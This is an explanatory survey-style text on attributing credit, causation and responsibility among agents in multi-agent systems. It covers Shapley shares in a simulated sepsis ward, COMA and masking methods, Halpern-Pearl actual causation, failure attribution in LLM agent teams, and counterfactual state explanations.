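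Start with all later actions as recorded, and switch the agents one at a time to their actions from the alternative world. Each switch changes the expected outcome by some amount. An agent's share is the average of its changes over all possible orders of switching:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[\text{ASE}^{S \cup \{j\}} - \text{ASE}^{S}\right].$$

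Here $S$ is the group of agents that have already switched, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before agent $j$.

Suppose the clinician-specific effect were 0.10 and the AI-specific effect 0.16. If the clinician switches first, the clinician adds 0.10 and the AI adds the remaining 0.274. If the AI switches first, it adds 0.16 and the clinician adds 0.214. The averages over the two orders are 0.157 for the clinician and 0.217 for the AI, which sum to 0.374.

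These shares match the published case. According to the paper, 73.5 percent of the total effect remains after removing the part that passes through the AI, so the AI's share is 26.5 percent of 0.82, or about 0.217. The other 0.157 passes through the clinician's own later decisions.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, as Young proved in 1985:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total agent-specific effect.
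- Invariance: an agent whose switch never changes the expected outcome gets 0.
- Symmetry: two agents whose switches always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's share depends only on the differences its own switches make, and if all of these are at least as large in one model as in another, so is its share.

These conditions make sense for sharing out a sum, but they don't settle whether a sum is what the reviewer needs.

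### Dividing the environment's part

The remaining 0.446 passes through the patient states from step 11 to the end. The paper divides it among those states by adapting Janzing and colleagues' intrinsic causal contribution, which measures how much a variable's own noise adds to the uncertainty about a result.

The reverse state-specific effect is an average over many draws of the noise. In each draw, the reviewer calculates $\Delta = Y_I - Y_a$, the difference between the mixed and alternative worlds. The reviewer then imagines learning the noise one step at a time, in order, and records how much each step reduces the expected variance of $\Delta$. A state that accounts for half the reduction gets half the effect. The shares add up to the whole effect as long as $\Delta$ varies between draws.

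For example, suppose vasopressors save the patient only if step 12 goes well, with probability 0.9, and step 13 also goes well, with probability 0.5, and that the patient always dies in the mixed world. Then $\Delta$ is $-1$ with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$. Learning the noise of step 12 lowers the expected variance by 9 percent, to $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, and step 13 accounts for the other 91 percent of the variance.

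The two steps were equally necessary for the patient's survival. Step 12 gets a small share only because it was likely to go well. The measure identifies the states a reviewer most needs to know to predict the effect, which may not be the ones that matter most medically. In the published case, step 13 gets almost the entire share, so knowing what the patient's state would have been at that step would remove nearly all the uncertainty.

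If the environment and the policies involve no chance, the variance is 0 and the method does not divide the effect. When it does, the noise assigned to each state includes noise in the actions agents take there, so a clinician's random decision to override the AI can raise the share of "the patient's state".

### Results from the simulated ward

The 2024 experiments used 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have prevented a failure with probability at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40 percent of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A reviewer who credited the alternative treatment itself in these cases would often have been wrong.

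*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* tests the full decomposition on 600 failed treatments from the same ward. In these episodes, 8,728 alternative actions had a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the separate clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the total agent-specific effect by up to 95 percent, whereas the Shapley shares always summed to that total, as the theorem guarantees.

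As in the 2024 experiments, the part of the effect attributed to the clinician shrank as trust in the AI rose, reaching 0 at complete trust, while the AI's part grew. In the earlier experiments, path-specific effects had wrongly given a positive value to a clinician who accepted all of the AI's recommendations.

This trend is a good check that the method behaves sensibly, but the design of the ward makes it almost inevitable, since a clinician who never intervenes can't transmit an effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that agent-specific effects could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. However, calculating them requires a model of the clinician's policy, which already contains the override rate.

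To divide the reverse state-specific effect among patient states, the researchers kept the 437 actions for which it was large and variable enough. For most of these actions, a few states accounted for nearly all of the effect, whether the episode ended four or ten rounds after the action.

Repeating the calculations with ten sets of random draws changed the estimates very little. The conclusions also held under five other orders of the noise, though this is limited reassurance, as it was for the 2024 results. All the results concern failures that a single action would probably have prevented, so the split may differ for ordinary decisions.

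### A planner and two couriers

The paper's other test uses a grid where the true answers are known. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning collect coloured objects and deliver them to matching locations. A language model, Llama 2, plans for them, telling them what to pick up and where to take it. Some cells carry a random penalty, which is much smaller for an agent carrying an object of the cell's colour.

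In the recorded episode, both couriers collected pink objects and delivered them through pink cells, for a total reward of 183.2. The researchers then forced courier 2 to pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending courier 2 to the green location, and the total reward in one sampled replay was 199.0.

The penalties in this replay show how differently the parts of an effect can behave. Leaving out the delivery rewards, the paper's table of penalties gives the following losses for courier 2, with the same noise throughout:

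| Object | Route | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Pink, as recorded | Pink, as recorded | 100 |
| Green | Green | 55 |
| Pink, as recorded | Green | 190 |
| Green | Pink, as recorded | 280 |

The total effect on penalties is a gain of 45. The agents' part is a loss of 90, because the new route is worse for someone carrying a pink object. The reverse state-specific effect is $55 - 190 = -135$, and subtracting it from the agents' part gives the total effect, $-90 + 135 = 45$. Adding the ordinary state-specific effect of $-180$ to the agents' part would instead give $-270$. Percentages are of little use here because the agents would account for minus 200 percent of the gain and the environment for 300 percent.

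The full calculation assigned the agents' part of the effect entirely to courier 2. It assigned none to courier 1 because that courier's behaviour didn't change. The planner changed its instruction but was also assigned none, because instructions don't move anything on the grid. All the estimates were within one standard error of the true values.

The researchers ran a second version in which they left courier 2 alone and forced the planner to ask for the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through courier 2's later actions rather than through the environment. How an effect divides therefore depends on which decision the reviewer changes, even if the resulting episodes are identical.

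### The cost of a larger team

A full Shapley calculation needs an agent-specific effect for every group of agents. The number of groups grows from three with two agents to more than a million with twenty. Approximate methods sample only some of the groups, so the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of agents. The resulting shares still sum to the total effect.

The division among states needs a separate variance calculation for each time step, and each calculation takes many replays. A reviewer can save work by grouping neighbouring steps. If one state accounts for nearly all the variance, as in the published case, repeatedly halving the episode will locate it quickly.

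Slow agents lengthen the analysis because every replay has to query each agent for its action in each new state. On the grid, the language model took up more than 90 percent of the replay time. A team of only such models would be slow to review even if it were small.

### Does a share answer the reviewer's question?

The planner's share of 0 is correct by definition, but it could mislead a reviewer, because courier 2 took the green route on the planner's instruction. The calculation copies courier 2's moves from the alternative world without checking whether courier 2 would have made them without the new instruction. An agent that influences others but never acts on the environment directly, such as a manager who only gives orders, will always get a share of 0.

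To test whether the planner's response mattered, a reviewer can run another replay in which courier 2 picks up the green object but the planner is forced to repeat its original instruction. Courier 2 then follows its policy from there. The difference between this replay and the ordinary one is the effect of the planner changing its instruction, including everything courier 2 did because of that change.

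Shapley shares also don't show how the agents' responses combine. In the sepsis case, the published shares are consistent with separate effects of 0.10 for the clinician and 0.16 for the AI. They are also consistent with 0 and 0.06, in which case almost nothing would have been gained unless both had responded, and with 0.15 and 0.21, in which case each response would have helped nearly as much alone. A hospital deciding whether to retrain the AI, the clinicians or both would need to know which of these was true. It could find out from the separate effects, which the reviewer has already computed to get the shares.

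Even a share that measures the right thing measures only influence. Judging blame also requires considering what each agent could have foreseen. Triantafyllou and colleagues urge researchers to check that such measures agree with human intuitions and norms before anyone uses them in a hospital.

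## Which agents get the credit or the blame?

When agents share a reward, the reward each one learns from depends partly on the others' luck and skill. A robot that chose a bad route still gets a high reward if its partner chose well, so training may reinforce the bad choice. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out each agent's contribution. Despite its name, the best-known solution, counterfactual multi-agent (COMA) policy gradients, measures what an action is worth on average, which can mislead a reviewer who wants to judge a single episode.

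### Credit during training

An older solution, the difference reward, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as standing still, while the others acted as before:

$$D_i = G(s, \mathbf{a}) - G(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ contains the other agents' actions. Anything the agent did not affect cancels out. But someone has to choose the default action and work out the reward it would have produced, often by rerunning a simulator.

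Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs neither a default action nor extra simulator runs. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the state and every agent's action. It estimates $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, the total reward the team can expect if the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then follow their policies. COMA subtracts a baseline, which is the average of this value over all the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by its policy:

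$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid I_i)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a'_i)).$$

The result is the action's advantage. Suppose an agent has three actions with values 10, 4 and 1, and its policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The baseline is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 6.4$. The first action therefore has an advantage of 3.6, and the others have −2.4 and −5.4. Training makes the first action more likely and the others less likely. A difference reward for the first action would be 6 if the second action was the default, or 9 if the third was.

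COMA involves no abduction. The critic's values are averages over everything that might happen after the action, so they are interventional and belong on the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy. In the original river crossing, the bridge is blocked with probability 0.3. If the critic has no information about the blockage, the bridge is worth 7 to robot 1 and the ford 6, leaving out robot 2's reward, which is the same either way. If robot 1 chooses each route half the time, the bridge has an advantage of 0.5, even in an episode where it is blocked and the ford would have earned robot 1 6 more.

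The difference reward can be a true counterfactual if the state and actions fully determine the outcome. In the number-matching game that Kim and colleagues used, the reward depends only on what the agents saw and picked, so there is no noise to infer. With random rewards, the comparison is a counterfactual only if both runs use the same noise.

### Randomising an agent's actions

COMA works during training and needs access to the critic. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose EMAI, which works on trained teams and needs only each agent's observations and actions. Its premise is that if an agent matters at some moment, making it act randomly at that moment will change the team's reward.

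Trying this separately for every agent at every step would take too many runs. Chen and colleagues instead train one masking agent for each team member. At each step, the masking agent either leaves its team member's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The masking agents earn a bonus for every replacement, but they have to keep the team's reward close to its usual level, which the researchers estimate from 500 ordinary episodes. A team member counts as important if its masking agent is unlikely to replace its action.

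The researchers tested EMAI on seven tasks: three battles in the video game StarCraft, two football scenarios and two navigation problems. At each step, they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI rated most important. They measured the change in reward and divided it by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked by chance. In every task, EMAI's ratio was higher than those of three other methods, by 11 to 118 percent. In the largest battle, with 27 units against 30, the other methods did about as well as picking an agent by chance, or worse.

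They also tried two practical uses. In one, they attacked the team by adding noise to the most important agent's observations. In the other, they patched the team by replacing that agent's action with one from a similar situation in a high-scoring episode. The table gives the average change in team reward, with the best of the three other methods for comparison:

| Task | Attack, EMAI | Attack, best other | Patch, EMAI | Patch, best other |
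|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, three against one | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
| Navigation, spreading out | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Navigation, with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

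Of 36 people who watched replays with the important agents marked, 75 percent thought EMAI's choices matched human intuition better, and 58 percent found them helpful for spotting flaws in the team's strategy.

EMAI is interventional, like COMA. Its randomised runs are new episodes with new chance events, so its scores describe how much an agent usually matters in a given situation. They don't show whether the agent helped or harmed the team, because both the stated objective and the fidelity test use the absolute change in reward. An agent could therefore count as important even if its trained behaviour was worse than random actions.

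Another problem is that EMAI might rate interchangeable agents differently. If either of two defenders could stop an attack, the masking agents can earn a bonus by randomising one defender's actions, as long as they leave the other's unchanged. EMAI might then rate the randomised defender as unimportant and the other as important.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) builds similar masking into training. Each agent has a network that determines when to randomise its actions, and the agents share lists of the states in which they have already randomised them. To test the states that the method identifies as critical, Maliha and Hougen randomised the agents' actions there and measured the loss of reward. In four games and driving tasks, the loss was 15 to 16 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for four other methods. In the football task with three attackers, the reward fell by 3.25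 with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with EMAI.

The paper's text describes these drops as the smallest, but its figures show that they are the largest, which is the better result by the paper's own criterion. The comparison provides little evidence about credit within a team, because MAGIC-MASK mainly identifies critical moments and its agents train in separate copies of the environment. The main formula for training the masking network is weak, since it only pushes the average output towards 0.5. A network that gave 0.5 in every state would satisfy it, so finding the critical states depends on further terms that preserve the reward.

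### What caused this outcome?

An agent can matter a great deal on average yet have nothing to do with a particular accident. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish what tends to cause an outcome from its actual cause, the event that brought it about in a given case.

Suppose two monitoring agents detect smoke in a warehouse, neither raises the alarm, and the warehouse burns down. Under the standard legal test, an action is a "but-for" cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If either agent alone could have set off the alarm, both failures are but-for causes, since the warehouse would have survived if either agent had acted. But if the alarm sounds only when both agents signal, neither failure is a but-for cause by itself, because changing one agent's action would have made no difference while the other stayed silent.

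The usual remedy is to apply the but-for test to sets of actions. The two silences together are a but-for cause, because the warehouse would have survived if neither agent had stayed silent. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the test. This excludes agents whose actions made no difference. Each silence is then part of a cause but not a cause on its own.

Treating a set of actions as the cause works less well when agents react to what happened earlier. In their 2022 work on Dec-POMDPs, Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and whose policy is to poison it at each chance unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If we change only the first action, the assassin poisons the water at the second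 chance and the victim still dies. The but-for cause is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second, but it is odd to say that not poisoning the water helped to kill the victim.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more flexible test, which Halpern revised in 2015. An action, or a minimal set of actions, is an actual cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome while certain other actions, called the contingency, stayed as they actually were. In the example, the assassin did not poison the victim a second time, and the reviewer can hold that fixed. The victim then survives without the early poisoning, so the early poisoning is the cause.

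Holding actions fixed can also make an action count as a cause when it isn't one. In another example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard protects the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim survives, so the Halpern-Pearl test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

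Triantafyllou and colleagues solve both problems by using each agent's information state, meaning what it knew when it acted. The reviewer starts from a minimal but-for set and replays the episode with those actions changed. Each changed action belongs to the actual cause if the agent's information state is the same in the replay as in the record, and to the contingency if it is different.

For the assassin with two chances, the but-for set contains both actions. The early poisoning is the cause because the assassin knew the same things at that point in the record and the replay. The later action is only a contingency because by then the water was poisoned in the record but not in the replay. In the bodyguard case, poisoning the wine is a but-for cause by itself, since the victim would have survived if the assassin had poisoned the protected water instead. A set that also included the bodyguard's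 action would not be minimal.

| Case | But-for test with sets | Halpern-Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin would have tried again | Poisoning early and not poisoning late | Poisoning early | Poisoning early |
| Assassin watches the bodyguard | Poisoning the wine | Poisoning the wine; also protecting the water | Poisoning the wine |

All three definitions assume that the reviewer knows the equations and the noise. When transitions or policies are random, the same record can have different actual causes under different noise mechanisms. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Gumbel-max mechanism in their experiments.

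### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that an agent bears less responsibility if more actions would have had to change along with its own. Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this to sequential decisions. For each actual cause, let $k$ be the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and let $m$ be the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value of $m/k$ over all the causes, or 0 if no cause includes any of its actions.

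If the warehouse alarm needs both agents to raise it, their two actions together form one cause, and each agent's responsibility is 1/2. If either agent could have raised it alone, each action is a separate cause, and each agent's responsibility is 1. Unlike Shapley shares, degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total.

The measure assigns less responsibility to an agent who would have persisted in wrongdoing. An assassin who would not have tried again has a responsibility of 1, while the assassin who would have poisoned the water later has only 1/2, because the later action adds to $k$. To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the agent's own contingency actions from $k$, which restores the second assassin's responsibility to 1.

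They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all the causes. With $c$ numbering each combination of a cause, its contingency and the alternative actions, the agent's responsibility is

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c},$$

where $b_c$ is the weight and $k_c$ no longer includes the agent's own contingency actions. An agent that could have prevented the outcome in many ways can then get a higher score than one that could have done so in only one way. But averaging can also hide a difference. With equal weights, each warehouse agent gets 1/2 whether the alarm needs one agent or both. In the case where one is enough, agent 1's score is the average of 1 for its own failure and 0 for agent 2's. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent could have prevented the fire alone should therefore look at the list of causes as well as the score.

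### Who lost the card game?

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to $N$. In every round, a prize card is turned up, everyone plays a card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The researchers treated one team as the agents under review and the other as part of the environment, then looked for the actions that caused the agents to lose or draw.

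In one five-round game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All four players matched every prize, so every round was a tie and the game ended 0–0. Even this simple game had 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. For example, if one agent had opened with its 1 instead of its 5, the team would have lost the biggest prize but won the game by a point with the cards it had saved.

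The choice of weights affected which agent was judged more responsible. Counting each cause once gave most of the responsibility to one agent, Ag0. As the researchers counted more of the alternative actions and contingencies, responsibility shifted towards its partner, Ag1. Ag1 could have improved the result by changing its opening card in three ways, and Ag0 in only two.

The researchers then analysed 250 games with four to eight rounds. In six-round games, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, two or more actions counted as part of a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and three or more under the but-for definition, even though the agent's information had changed in the replay. Most six-round games had at least 13 causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and in most of them at least four failed the stricter test of minimality. Correcting these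 errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the method.

Those figures are for the games with the largest changes, so the typical effect is smaller. The researchers also count an error whenever a definition breaks either of two rules they introduced themselves. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but to show that theirs is the best one, they would have to compare the definitions' verdicts with human judgements of the same cases.

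Their program finds causes by trying every combination of alternative actions, which they limited to at most four actions per combination. This is feasible for a short card game, but not for a long episode with many agents. They also knew the exact noise and policies.

### Responsibility without blame

An agent can cause an accident without being to blame for it. When robot 1 chose the bridge, it could not see that the bridge was blocked. Its choice was still an actual cause of earning nothing, with a responsibility of 1.

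Chockler and Halpern therefore separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed about the situation. They define an agent's degree of blame as its expected responsibility across the situations it considers possible. Before setting out, robot 1 faced a 0.3 chance of a blockage, in which case it would have a responsibility of 1 for earning nothing. If the bridge was open, it would earn 10 and have a responsibility of 0. Its degree of blame is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$.

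Better information can raise an agent's blame without changing its responsibility. In the earlier example, where blockages were more common after rain, a robot that could detect rain and took a blocked bridge would have a degree of blame of 0.6 after rain and 0.1 in dry weather, equal to the blockage rates in those conditions.

A trained network's output doesn't include its beliefs, so the reviewer has to decide which probabilities to use. Suppose the robot has a rain sensor but its policy ignores the reading, so it behaves the same whether or not it rains. The reviewer could use 0.3, since the rain didn't affect the choice, or 0.6, since the information was available. Using 0.6 after rain makes more sense if the reviewer wants to know whether the engineers should have trained the robot differently.

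The degree of blame also ignores how much reward an agent would have given up by acting differently. In dry weather, the bridge is worth 9 on average and the ford 6, so few people would blame the robot for taking the bridge. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a separate account of blameworthiness and intention in 2018, which Meir Friedenberg and Halpern extended to groups of agents a year later. Triantafyllou and colleagues analyze only responsibility.

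### Influence in teams of language models

Many newer teams consist of language models that pass messages. One agent may plan, another search the web and a third write the answer. These agents usually don't learn from a shared reward while they work, but engineers still need to know which of them affected the result. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats research on causal attribution in sequential decisions, including that of Triantafyllou and colleagues, as a theoretical foundation for analysing failures in such teams. In practice, most methods use much looser counterfactual reasoning.

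*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by their influence on the final answer. It runs the team on a set of typical requests and records every message. For each agent, a language model then writes a replacement message that is as different as possible from the original but still a valid response. The rest of the team continues from the replacement. The ranking depends on how much the replacement changes the final answer and whether it changes which agents act or the order in which they act.

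To measure the change in a text, the method converts both versions into vectors and calculates the distance between them. It then corrects for the size of the change that it made itself:

$$\text{corrected change} = \text{change in final answer} - F \times \text{change in agent's message},$$

where $F$ is the fraction of agent activations that had yet to finish. Suppose the method replaces the message of the second of four agents, so that $F$ is 3/4. If the message changes by 0.4 and the final answer by 0.5, the corrected change is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. The influence score combines this with the change in the order of agents, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

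Giloni and colleagues generated 30 test teams with 230 functions between them. No true ranking of the agents by influence exists for these teams, so they compared CAIR with a statistical model trained on 150 runs of each function. CAIR picked the same most influential agent as the model in 76 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for the better of two methods that use only the connections between agents. CAIR's whole ranking matched the model's in 29 percent of cases. When the agents worked in a fixed order, one of the connection-based methods picked the top agent more often than CAIR, in 48 percent of cases compared with 35 percent.

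The ranking can save time when checking a team's messages for toxic content. Checking only the more influential half of the agents cut the running time by 28 percent and lowered the share of non-toxic answers by about 5 percent, compared with checking every agent.

Influence in this sense is neither credit nor blame, since a replacement would raise an agent's score equally whether it turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. CAIR also doesn't hold the later agents' random choices fixed, so some of the measured change may come from chance. For a new request, it uses the ranking from the most similar request in its set instead of running replacements.

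### Finding the mistake in a failed run

Engineers who debug a failed run usually want to know, more specifically, which agent made the mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task as automated failure attribution, along with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains logs of 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm designed most of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers built by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

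Zhang and colleagues call an agent's mistake a decisive error if the team would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If there are several such mistakes, the earliest counts. But their definition also adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness", so the other agents do not respond according to their policies.

For example, suppose a search agent finds the wrong population figure at step 3, and another agent makes an arithmetic error at step 7. Either error alone makes the answer wrong. If the reviewer corrects only step 3 and lets the other agents act as they would have, the arithmetic error remains and the run still fails. Neither error is a but-for cause by itself, as with the alarm that needed both agents. Under the benchmark's definition, the reviewer also corrects step 7, so step 3 becomes the decisive error. Taken literally, the definition would even count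 a harmless mistake at step 2, since correcting it and everything after it also leads to success.

Three experts chose the labels by judgment rather than by applying this definition mechanically. They read the logs, picked the most serious mistakes and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. This took them 84 hours, and they were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with the experts' opinions about what would have happened, and nobody tested those opinions by rerunning the teams.

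In 2025, language models were poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. GPT-4o, given a whole log but not the correct answer to the question, named the right agent about half the time. It found the right step in 13.5 percent of the short logs and 3.5 percent of the long ones, worse than random guessing. Judging one step at a time raised these figures to 15.3 and 8.8 percent. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were more useful in aggregate, and each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault across all the Magentic-One failures.

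Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, tried to improve on this by putting Pearl's three steps into the prompt. The model has to suggest a hidden reason for a suspicious action, such as a false assumption, state what the agent should have done, then imagine the next three to five messages and predict whether the team would have succeeded. With this prompt, the model found the right step in 47.5 percent of the short logs and 29.3 percent of the long ones, compared with 16.7 and 12.1 percent with a plain prompt.

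The prompt resembles Pearl's calculation only loosely. The model writes down one plausible explanation instead of weighing all the noise values that fit the record. It also predicts the result without using equations or running the team again. Some of the gain came from simply numbering the steps in the log, since the researchers report that accuracy dropped sharply without the numbers. They also state that an AI system carried out about 95 percent of the work, including the experiments, and advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

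*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers a causal graph from the logs using statistical methods and compares the agents using Shapley values. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draw a graph showing which messages reused earlier work. Another model starts from a suspicious message and follows the links backwards, checking the original log along the way, until no earlier message explains the error.

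The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When for methods without access to the correct answer to the question. Apart from random guessing and GPT-4o, which come from the original benchmark, the figures are from a comparison that Bakish and colleagues published in August 2026:

| Method | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
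| Random guessing | 19.1 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 13.5 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 22.4 | 67.2 | 50.0 |
| Causal graph and Shapley values | 36.0 | 18.2 | 48.5 | 56.8 |
| Abduct, act, predict | 47.5 | 29.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Adaptive influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 63.8 |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the short logs, giving Claude Opus 5 the whole log works almost as well as the three-step prompt did with an older model. The influence graph adds another 9 points, which beats the previous best result on these logs, 51.6 percent, by four or five logs out of 125. On the long logs, it ties with two earlier methods at 17 out of 58. One of these, CHIEF, identifies the right agent more often, in 72.4 percent of cases.

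The percentages are higher for agents than for steps partly because the agent is easier to identify. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, one agent may act many times in a run, so a prediction can name the right agent and the wrong step. Some studies, including a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also accept a step close to the labelled one. By this measure, Bakish and colleagues place 84 percent of the errors in short logs within three steps. But a margin of three steps either way can cover seven of the ten steps in such a log. Zhang and colleagues had left the short logs out of their own test of this measure for that reason.

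An engineer who suspects a particular message can test it by restoring the run up to that step, correcting the message and letting the team continue. Because the models' replies are partly random, the engineer needs to run several attempts with the correction and the same number with the original message. If the team succeeds in nine of ten attempts with the correction and four of ten without it, the correction probably helps, but the failure was also partly bad luck. These success rates are averages over new random choices. To find out whether the correction would have made the original run succeed, the engineer would also need to reproduce the models' random choices and whatever the websites and tools returned that day.

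## What change in the situation would alter an agent's decision?

After finding the decision that caused a failure, a reviewer still has to work out why the agent made it. To do this, the reviewer changes the situation, leaves the agent free to choose, and looks for the point at which it chooses differently.

Suppose two warehouse robots are approaching the same crossing, and robot 1 has to go first or wait. Its policy uses two inputs: the distance $d$ to robot 2 in metres, and $c$, which is 1 if robot 2 is carrying a load and 0 if it isn't. Robot 1 goes if its score is positive, where

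$$\text{score} = 0.5d - 2c - 1,$$

and waits otherwise. In the recorded episode, robot 2 was 4 metres away and carrying a load. The score was −1, so robot 1 waited.

Robot 1 would change its decision and go if the distance exceeded 6 metres with robot 2 still loaded. It would also go at 4 metres if robot 2 were unloaded, because the score would then be +1.

### The nearest situation with a different decision

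Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as a minimal change to the real state that makes the policy choose a different action. For a recorded state $s$ and an alternative action $a'$, the problem is

$$\min_{s'} \; \text{dist}(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a',$$

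where $\text{dist}$ measures how far apart two states are. We can solve this by hand for robot 1, but a neural network with thousands of inputs requires a search.

The answer depends on the distance measure. If we count how many inputs change, the two answers for robot 1 tie, because each changes one input. If we add up the numerical changes, unloading robot 2 is the smaller change, since $c$ changes by 1 and $d$ by more than 2. But if the robot's software recorded distance in kilometres, $d$ would change by only about 0.002, and moving robot 2 further away would be the smaller change.

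### What makes a good answer?

A small change that flips the decision may still be useless if the resulting situation could never occur. Gajcin's *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a chess position without kings. She also argues that states with similar features can be hard to reach from one another. Suppose a farmer asks an AI system why it predicts a poor tomato harvest. "You should have planted beans" changes only one feature, but the farmer would have to go back to the start of the season to act on it. Watering more yesterday would have been a much smaller change in practice.

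Gajcin therefore proposes five requirements for a counterfactual state:

- Validity: the policy chooses the alternative action there.
- Reachability: a sequence of actions leads to it from the recorded state or from a state shortly before.
- Recency: the sequence is short.
- Plausibility: the agent's own policy would be likely to take those actions.
- Certainty of outcome: the sequence reliably leads to the alternative decision, even if chance affects what happens on the way.

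A change may also alter the decision only if everything else stays the same. Unloading robot 2 makes robot 1 go when the distance is 4 metres, but not when it is 1 metre. A distance of 7 metres makes robot 1 go whether or not robot 2 is loaded. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) call the first case weak validity and the second strong validity. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, but a policy without randomness is also a classifier, with actions as its classes.

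Strong validity is more useful to a reviewer, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide it using only values that differ from the recorded ones. Suppose a robot goes if exactly one of two lights is on, and both are off. Switching on one light makes the robot go only if the other stays off, and switching on both makes it wait, so no set of new values guarantees that it will go. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods guarantee only the weaker property.

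### Redrawing the game screen

Olson and colleagues looked for counterfactual states of agents that play Atari games from the screen image. They first tried an existing method that alters individual pixels, but it either left the picture unchanged or filled it with "snow". They then trained neural networks to redraw the whole screen.

An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Training discourages the encoder from keeping information that would reveal the agent's choice of action. A generator learns to redraw the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it must use the probabilities to fill in whatever affects the choice.

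To find a counterfactual state, the method starts from the agent's internal representation of the screen, which another network has converted into a code $z_0$. It searches for a nearby code $z$ that minimises

$$\|z - z_0\|^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(a'|z)\big).$$

The first term keeps the code close to the original, and the second makes the alternative action more likely. The generator then produces a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

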